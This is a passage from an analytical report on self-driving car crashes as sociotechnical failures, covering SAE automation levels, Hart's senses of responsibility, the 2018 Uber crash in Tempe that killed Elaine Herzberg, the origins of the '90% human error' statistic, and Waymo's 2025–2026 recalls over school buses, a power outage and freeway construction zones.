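# Self-driving car failures as sociotechnical failures: responsibility, liability and public trust

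## Who and what is involved when a car drives itself

A self-driving car performs the whole driving task itself, within set limits, and nobody inside has to supervise. Software takes in data from cameras and other sensors, identifies what is on the road, and steers, brakes and accelerates. In 2012 California passed a law allowing tests on public roads, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities. When a human driver hits somebody, police, insurers and courts begin with what the driver did. With a self-driving car there may be no driver, or only a person who had a small part in events, such as an employee minding a test car. Many people and organisations have made the decisions that a driver would otherwise make, mostly long before the trip. Arguments over who should answer for a crash still tend to start from the narrower question of whose job it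 was to watch the road.

### Whose job it is to watch the road

Most engineers and many lawmakers use the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. The levels split the driving task between a person and a system. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

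| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready |
| 4 | System | System | System, within set limits |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

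For responsibility, the important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 2 system is a form of driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and stay in charge. (SAE International reserves the term "driver assistance" for Level 1, but the wider use is common.) Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who picks up a phone while the system is on still has the role of driver, because the levels describe what the design expects of each party rather than what each party does.

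At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond when the system asks, or when something plainly breaks. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without listening for it. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert, and then the person is expected to act. At Levels 4 and 5, everyone in the car is a passenger, even someone behind the wheel, and the car must be able to stop without help. Robotaxis, the driverless taxis that people hail with an app, are Level 4.

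The levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles because, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* notes, a feature may not always be engaged or even available. One person can drive to the freeway, become a passenger while a Level 4 feature is on, and drive again from the exit. An investigator therefore has to establish which feature was running at impact. The maker of each feature assigns its level, and SAE International presents the levels as technical rather than legal categories. Lawmakers have built on them anyway. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rulebook, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treats Levels 3, 4 and 5 alike as "autonomous", although a Level 3 car still needs a human ready to take over.

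### Limits, minders and helpers

The "set limits" of a self-driving car are its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. Engineers call this the "operational design domain". A domain can be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A robotaxi's domain might be a mapped part of a city in most weather.

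The domain can be limited by weather and road conditions as well as by geography. When rain starts or lane markings fade for a stretch, the system has to determine whether conditions are still within its limits. If they are not, or if a part fails, a Level 4 car must reach a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. It can do this by pulling on to the shoulder or, in some cases, by stopping in its lane. Stopping in the lane may be safest for the passengers but seriously obstruct an ambulance behind them.

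Companies employ safety drivers to sit in test vehicles, watch them drive and intervene when needed. Moment to moment, the work resembles that of an ordinary motorist using driver assistance, but the developer intends the software to drive unsupervised one day. The California DMV classes the vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not anyone is monitoring it. A car built for Level 4 may therefore carry someone whose whole job is to watch the road, which readers would not expect from the levels alone.

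Britain's *Code of Practice* (2023) for trials requires more of safety drivers than Level 3 requires of the person in the driver's seat. Safety drivers must monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and resume control when necessary, even without a demand from the system. They may do both from outside the vehicle. Under the code, the organisers are responsible for a safe trial whatever the safety driver does. The government revised its wording on safety drivers in June 2026 to simplify and clarify it, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

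Remote support is provided by distant staff who advise or direct a self-driving car when it is stuck or its software cannot determine how to proceed. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The software is still driving, and the assistant has only supplied information. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time over a wireless link, and that person is the driver. The distinction could matter a good deal after a crash, since mistaking a solid object for a bag would be bad advice from an assistant but bad driving from a remote driver who ran into it.

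How well remote support works depends on staffing as much as on software. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. Since July 2026 companies in California have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Remote staff there need a driving licence, but the state accepts foreign licences, so staff can work from another country.

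### Everyone else with a hand in the trip

A single robotaxi ride involves several companies, or several departments of one company. A developer writes and trains the driving software and sets the operating domain. A car maker, often a different firm, builds the vehicle. Zeekr, for example, makes the Ojai, which carries Waymo's sixth-generation system. California's rules blur the distinction between developer and manufacturer by counting anyone who installs self-driving technology in a vehicle as a manufacturer. A fleet operator checks that each car is roadworthy, dispatches it, repairs it, and deals with the police when they stop it. The owner of a private car does much of this work and also decides when to switch the system on.

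The people who run the road are also involved. A road authority paints the lanes, sets the signals and approves closures. Road crews and police change the layout at short notice, using cones, parked vehicles and hand signals meant for human drivers. Emergency officials in California can now also send a company an electronic order to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulator decides who may operate. In California, a developer of ordinary-sized cars must log 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it may test without one.

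Other road users also make decisions, such as stepping off a kerb, braking hard or running a red light. A few have interfered on purpose, including activists who immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Four ways of being responsible

With so many parties involved, several can be "responsible for the crash", each in a different sense. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated these different senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it, though he blamed the storms. A court held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

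Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapted Hart's scheme to machines. An invented crash shows the four senses coming apart.

A road crew closes one lane of a street at night. A passing robotaxi's software misclassifies the cones, and the car enters the closed lane and breaks a worker's leg. Months earlier, a manager at the developer saw test results that revealed this weakness and hid them to avoid delaying the launch. The fleet operator, a separate company, knew nothing about this, but under local law it must compensate anyone its cars injure. The crew's foreman, whose job was to keep the workers safe, had set out the cones exactly as the manual required.

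- Causally, the software is responsible. Its misclassification helped to produce the injury.
- Morally, the manager is. He knew of the danger, could have acted, and chose to conceal it.
- Legally, the fleet operator is, in the sense that it has to pay.
- By role, the foreman is. The workers' safety was his responsibility before the crash and during it, even though he did nothing wrong.

The senses of responsibility overlap more than this case suggests. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the manager's silence and the operator's decision to send the car out are also causes, and the manager may also face legal consequences. The software can be a cause and can have tasks, but on their account it cannot have duties. It cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise,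 or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person.

They also require that a role be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A role that expects a human to take over a self-driving car instantaneously is not achievable. The achievability condition matters for anyone who is formally assigned a role but has little ability to carry it out.

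### What officials can do after a crash

In a civil claim, the injured person or their family seeks compensation, usually money, from a person or company. The claim may rest on negligence, a product defect, or strict liability, which does not require fault. The parties can settle privately before a court decides what went wrong. Official guidance can affect the outcome. The British *Code of Practice* warns that failing to follow it may be relevant to liability and that following it does not guarantee immunity.

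The state brings criminal charges in order to punish. A conviction can lead to a fine or, for a human defendant, prison. The law must recognise the defendant, so prosecutors can charge a safety driver, an executive or, in some cases, a company, but not the software. Prosecutors must also meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant.

Regulators try to prevent future crashes and generally leave compensation for victims to the civil courts. They can order a recall, attach conditions to a permit or withdraw it. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. It took away Cruise's permit later that year, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path,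 and amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size, hours or territory, or require a person on board. Police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, but the California State Assembly points out that no specified penalty follows, whereas a human driver would face a fine and eventually the loss of a licence.

One crash can lead to a settlement, criminal proceedings and a safety investigation. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recounts that her family reached a confidential settlement with Uber within weeks and that criminal proceedings followed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, faulted the company's safety culture.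 *What's my role?* (2024) analyses the crash using the four senses of responsibility. It lists the driving system's late warning as a causal contribution but denies that the system has any moral agency.

### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026) reports that Waymo had over 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 rides a week, while its Amazon-backed rival Zoox was only starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Two weeks later California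 barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but continued driverless rides on city streets. It also kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

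## What makes a failure sociotechnical

A sociotechnical framing explains a failure by the interaction of technology, people, organisations, rules and surroundings, rather than by one faulty part or person. An investigator who uses it has to show how one contribution made another dangerous, not just list more culprits. For example, a car's late braking might be lethal only when the driver is distracted.

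A faulty component and human error are both simpler explanations for a failure than a sociotechnical one. In the first, a part did not work as it should have, and the remedy is to repair or recall it. In the second, somebody failed to do what the situation required, and the remedy is to retrain, punish or replace that person. An investigator can accept both findings and still want to know why the part was in the car and why the person was in the seat. The safety researcher Carl Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, argues that self-driving cars call for this further inquiry because people design, test, supervise and regulate them, and organisations shape how those people work. If he is right, a car without a driver is still exposed to the mistakes of the people who do this work.

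The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good case for comparing the three explanations because investigators documented it in unusual detail and each explanation fits part of the record.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with experimental driving software, which had been in control for 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

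| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane | Looking down |
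| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
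| 0.02 | Bicycle | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The changing labels made Herzberg's path harder to predict. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object. It also assigned likely goals by type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay put. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. With a steady pedestrian label, the software might have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement alone, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

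By the time the software recognised an emergency, only hard braking could have helped. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although police tests showed that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. They had also capped how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second, without telling the safety driver, in case the alarm was false or she took over. It then braked to the limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The design therefore ruled out hard braking when it could no longer prevent a crash but could still make it less severe.

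### A faulty component

Better equipment would probably have saved Herzberg. Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its software was driving. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A small loss of speed could have been enough to save her. According to a press report that Macrae cites, police calculated that she was 2.1 feet short of clearing the car.

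Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo's simulation also assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track with a real XC90 and a moving dummy. The NTSB's more cautious conclusion, that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, seems about right.

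But nothing in the car had broken. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it withheld emergency braking because its designers had programmed it to, fearing that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They had turned off Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Somebody looking for a defective part could miss these decisions. The technical conflict was real, but Uber's engineers solved it after the crash by changing the radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

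### A human error

The case against Vasquez is also strong. Her phone was streaming a television show for the entire trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been checking the tablet that displayed information about the software, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the "probable cause" of the crash.

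It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails. This tendency gets worse as the system improves, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But complacency does not fully explain her distraction. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so she had decided to watch or listen to something before the software could lull her that evening. Complacency better explains why a person who had made the trip so often might think this was safe.

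Uber had reason to expect such lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It caught that many even though supervisors seldom reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez.

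Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried two employees. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made the note-taking easier. The change allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Looking for pedestrians was not the second employee's main job, but a second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the person behind the wheel to watch television.

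### How the weaknesses combined

The NTSB traced these decisions to an inadequate safety culture, the shared values, attitudes and competencies that determine how an organisation manages safety. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The group had a policy of drug-testing operators after a crash. Vasquez's supervisor came to the scene at once, but nobody asked Vasquez to take a test.

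Arizona had required very little of Uber. A 2015 governor's order allowed tests on public roads without an application, as long as somebody inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to declare in writing that they met certain conditions. Uber did not have to do this because its cars had people in them. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate their quality.

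Together, these facts form a sociotechnical explanation. Uber's engineers could limit automatic braking because a safety driver was there to intervene. Its managers removed her colleague because the tablet had simplified the work. Arizona required no declaration because there was a person on board. They all relied on one employee to stay alert, and almost nobody checked whether she did. These decisions could be dangerous in combination even if none of them was reckless on its own.

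The road design is also part of the explanation, though it is harder to say how much it mattered. The speed limit was 45 mph, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Beside the crash site, the median had brick paving that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. Streetsblog USA noted that pedestrians had crossed there before. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB's broad inquiry described all this, but its list of contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and omitted the road layout, including the paving that may have suggested her route.

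### Who answered for it in law

Uber settled with the family and never faced a criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. She gave no further reasons and returned the case to Maricopa County, eight months before the NTSB completed its report.

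Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that the court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had left the business before her plea, having announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

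The law journal calls the car Level 3, while the NTSB says Uber was aiming for Level 4. Neither level describes Vasquez's job, because Uber required her to watch the whole time with her hands hovering over the wheel.

The only criminal conviction went to the person at the end of the chain. Some would call this a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a situation where a human takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The NTSB's wider account could have done little to correct this, because the agency does not assign fault and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

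### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae re-examined the crash to build a general framework for failures of this kind. He collected 48 documents: 18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant factor, grouped similar ones, and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. He arrived at 24 patterns of failure under five headings, whose initials form SOTEC.

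| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on one another | Misclassification prevented path prediction, which in turn delayed any braking |
| Organisational | Supervision, staffing, expertise and regulation | Uber had no safety management system and cut two operators to one |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | The software could not brake hard once a crash was certain |
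| Epistemic | What people know about the system and how they learn | Operators often met jaywalkers, but Uber had done little to prepare the software for them |
| Cultural | Shared values, assumptions and pressures | Managers assumed that a person could stay vigilant for long periods |

Macrae's analysis goes furthest beyond the NTSB's under its epistemic and cultural headings. Macrae cites reports that Uber's managers focused on accumulating autonomous miles, a figure the industry and press followed closely, and that this focus contributed to the decision to use one operator per car. In November 2017 the company reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride and, within days, disabled emergency braking in some circumstances. Staff could not halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. An experienced manager had complained that near misses went unexamined for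 days because the fleet was producing more incidents than Uber could review.

If these reports are accurate, the weaknesses had a common cause in commercial pressure, which favoured more miles, smoother rides and fewer staff. But much of this evidence comes from journalists' interviews with current and former employees, and Macrae qualifies it with "reportedly". It is weaker than the vehicle data and company records behind the NTSB's findings.

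Macrae's framework is better for identifying what contributed to a failure than for measuring how much each factor contributed. The one-second braking delay appears under both the structural and the technological headings, so counting patterns would not show which factor contributed most. Macrae studied one crash and had no comparison with companies that worked under similar pressures without killing anyone. He calls the framework provisional. It is probably most useful as a checklist, especially for investigators who would otherwise look only at the software or the driver.

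### Where the 90% figure comes from

Investigators of ordinary crashes also have to choose where to stop, and their choices lie behind one of the best-known arguments for self-driving cars. Human error, it is often claimed, causes more than 90% of crashes, so replacing human drivers could prevent most of them. Braun and Randell (2020), in *Futuramas of the present*, trace this figure to the Tri-Level Study, which researchers at Indiana University published between 1977 and 1979. They sorted causes into human, environmental and vehicular factors, and found:

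- human factors were probable causes in 92.6% of crashes;
- environmental factors were probable causes in 33.8%;
- vehicular factors were probable causes in 12.6%.

These figures add up to 139% because a crash could have more than one cause. The researchers' more conservative estimate was that human error was a cause in at least 64% of crashes. People went on to quote the 93% figure, usually without the other two.

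NHTSA later carried out a larger survey and got a similar result, although it criticised the Indiana study as outdated and limited to one small area. It assigned the "critical reason" for the crash, defined as the last event in the causal chain, to the driver in 94% of cases, to the vehicle in about 2% and to the environment in about 2%. This definition makes a large driver share very likely, because the driver is usually the last one able to act. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road with a high speed limit, the late braking is the critical reason because it comes last.

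Others then repeated this figure or similar ones. Braun and Randell quote a sentence from a European paper stating both that it was "well known" that more than 90% of accidents involved human error and that there was insufficient information about causes. Mercedes-Benz called a similar figure "a fact" on its website. In a statement attached to the NTSB's Tempe report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that crashes related to driver error typically exceed 90% of the total. The agency also said, in written testimony to the Senate on its Tempe findings, that the "large majority" of road deaths could be directly linked to human error.

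Braun and Randell argue that the coding scheme decides the result in advance, though they do not dispute the arithmetic. Coders can blame a vehicle only if it is defective, so a car that works perfectly and kills somebody at 45 mph does not count as a vehicular cause. Coders have no way to record that a transport system built on fast, heavy cars is dangerous even when everything works. Braun and Randell think later studies reached the same finding because they used the same categories. They suggest that one could just as well attribute 100% of crashes to the combination of car, driver and environment, and conclude that the only meaningful way to prevent deaths is to replace cars with safer forms of transport.

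The 100% figure is true but not very informative. It is useful for comparing cars with trains, but a cause present in every crash cannot explain why one junction has more crashes than another, or why drunk drivers crash more than sober ones. Braun and Randell acknowledge that nobody has studied how coders make these decisions, so their account of that work is partly imagined. They also accept that conventional road safety research has helped to reduce deaths in some countries, which suggests that its categories have some use.

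Their narrower point still holds. A count of last events cannot show how many crashes removing human drivers would prevent, because a self-driving car may make other mistakes, and because changing the road or the speed limit might have prevented many of the same crashes. The Tempe crash illustrates the problem with using the figure that way. A coder looking for the last failure before impact might well have recorded Vasquez's distraction. The death would then have counted as a reason to develop more self-driving software, even though it involved experimental driving software.

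### Does the framing change who is responsible?

The main argument that it does runs as follows.

1. Several parties could have prevented the harm.
2. Duties to prevent harm should follow the ability to prevent it.
3. The way people frame a failure determines whose ability they notice.
4. So the framing shifts responsibility.

Premise 1 is true of Tempe, though the evidence is stronger for some parties than others. Vasquez could have looked up, and Uber could have kept a second operator or left Volvo's braking on. The case for Arizona is more speculative. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced, recommends either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. A similar rule in Arizona might have saved Herzberg, but the NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether stricter state rules work. Other failures may involve a different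 mix of people and technology. For example, road crews as well as software were involved when Waymo's cars entered a construction closure in 2026.

Premise 2 is too strong. Herzberg could have prevented the crash by walking to the crosswalk, but few people would conclude that she had the same duties as Uber. The premise should also require that a party could reasonably foresee the harm and prevent it with reasonable effort. Uber could foresee the harm, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers while running software that made no allowance for them. Reviewing footage from cameras it had already installed would have taken little effort. Staying alert through a long shift is much harder, and the NTSB considers people "very poor" at monitoring automation. Porter and colleagues similarly require that the holder of a role be able to fulfil it. But leaving a phone switched off is easy,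 so Vasquez keeps at least that duty on any sensible version of the premise.

Premise 3 is a claim about how people behave, and the Tempe crash supports it only in part. The NTSB made six recommendations, to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators, and Uber. None of them concerned Vasquez personally, yet only she was prosecuted. Framing may not explain this difference, because prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime. Polk did not explain her decision about Uber, so nobody can tell whether a wider view of the crash would have changed it. Crash statistics are better evidence for the premise, because if coders must record the last event as the critical reason, a staffing decision made five months earlier cannot qualify, however important it was.

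The conclusion can also mean either that the framing changes who has duties or that it changes whom people hold responsible. If duties follow ability, Uber had its duties whether or not anyone noticed them, so the framing can change only whom people hold responsible. This more modest conclusion still matters in practice, because prosecutors do not charge parties whose part in the harm they have overlooked, and regulators do not restrain them.

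One objection to sociotechnical explanations is that they spread responsibility until nobody holds it. If the software, the safety driver, her managers, the state, the federal regulator and the road all contributed, anyone blamed can point to the other causes. This is a serious worry, particularly when the explanation ends in something like "culture", which no court can punish. Macrae's patterns have names like "governance gaps" and "supervisory degradation", and a writer could easily fill a whole report with such terms without mentioning anyone who made a decision.

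One person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. Two people who each fail to lock a door can both be fully to blame for the burglary. Compensation does have to be divided, but courts face that problem in any case with several defendants. The sociotechnical framing also needs investigators to link each contribution to somebody who could have acted differently, such as the managers who removed the second operator or the officials who let companies test without an application. The NTSB partly did this by addressing every recommendation to a specific recipient. However, it can only recommend, and naming those responsible does not guarantee that they will act. Arizona had still not changed its requirements when the report came out, 20 months after the crash.

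The other objection is that the framing excuses the developer. According to some theories that Macrae draws on, catastrophic failures may be inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. A company could use this to argue that nobody was to blame for a death. It could add that the regulator had permitted the tests and the pedestrian had crossed illegally, both of which were true in Tempe.

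In this case, the human-error explanation suited Uber because it placed the fault with an employee who had broken the company's written rule against phones. The wider explanation implicates Uber more than anyone else, because Uber had decided how most of the parts worked together, including the braking delay, the single operator and the test speed. Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it "predictable and avoidable". When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and limited its tests to 25 mph.

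## Roads designed for people

In Tempe, brick paving that looked like a footpath may have encouraged Herzberg to cross where the city did not want pedestrians to. Surroundings can also mislead a self-driving car, often in places where they would not mislead a person. Engineers, road crews and police officers constantly give drivers instructions designed for humans to understand.

Some road instructions are permanent and standard, such as signs, painted lines and traffic lights. Others last for a night or a minute, such as a row of cones or an officer's raised hand. Drivers also coordinate through eye contact and local custom. A flash of the headlights can mean "after you" in one place and "get out of the way" in another. People interpret these signals largely by working out what someone else wants. Two cones ten metres apart leave enough room for a car, but hardly any driver mistakes the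 gap for an entrance. Self-driving software has to arrive at the same behaviour from its training data, its maps and its developers' priorities, and a crew may close a lane an hour after the last map update.

When a car misreads such an instruction, the developer could have written better software, the road authority could have made the instruction easier for a machine to read or announced it in advance, and the operator could have kept the car away. A car has no duties, so saying that it "should have adapted" can only mean that the developer should have written better software. As in Tempe, a reasonable test of responsibility is which party could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with reasonable effort.

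Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 suits this test because the company had to explain several failures in federal recall filings. In these recalls, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and sends its cars new software, and the cars rarely go to a workshop. Waymo writes the software and also owns and runs the cars, so it is both developer and operator. Its decisions in each role are still separate, and it could correct one without the other.

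### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. They must stay stopped until the bus driver ends the signal, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's cars began to break the rule on stopping for school buses after a software release dated 20 August 2025, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Both rules make sense separately, but a human driver would see that a car isn't holding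 up a bus that has its stop arm out.

The road authority could have done very little about this, since a stop arm is among the clearest instructions drivers get. Waymo might have caught the fault by testing the release more thoroughly around stopped buses. Its monitoring detected a first case on 22 September, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had new software. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October, reasoning that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably passed other buses before.

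As an operator, Waymo also had to decide whether to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes and asked the company to do so. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

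Most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, as Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* when the agency opened a second inquiry in November 2026. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. If the violations stopped when the citations did, most of those after the update happened within a single winter. The pause Austin had asked for would have prevented many of these violations in the city at very little cost.

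Responsibility for one of those winter incidents is harder to assign. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote support the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver went by. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus, and a fifth human driver followed it.

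All five drivers presumably knew what a stop arm means, so the claim that a human would have understood the signal is true here, but understanding it did not make them stop. The software had stopped correctly, then drove on because a worker in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. The worker could have prevented this violation by answering correctly. Waymo could also have prevented it by designing the car to wait for as long as its cameras showed an extended stop arm, regardless of the worker's answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered incorrectly.

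### A city without traffic lights

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights and stranded Waymo's cars. California requires drivers to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. Human drivers manage this messily, by taking turns and watching each other's faces. Waymo said afterwards that its software follows the same rule but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation, and that the outage created a backlog of these requests.

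A single cautious car at a dark junction does little harm, but hundreds of cars running the same software requested confirmation at once and blocked roads. Human drivers hesitate too, but they do not all rely on one office for permission to proceed. Waymo could have prevented much of the blockage with more staff, or with software that needed less confirmation when lights failed across a whole district. The city could also have fitted more signals with backup batteries. It is fair to expect this of a road authority even without self-driving cars, because it helps human drivers too.

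### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to Nusca. By the following May, its cars had entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where work was going on.

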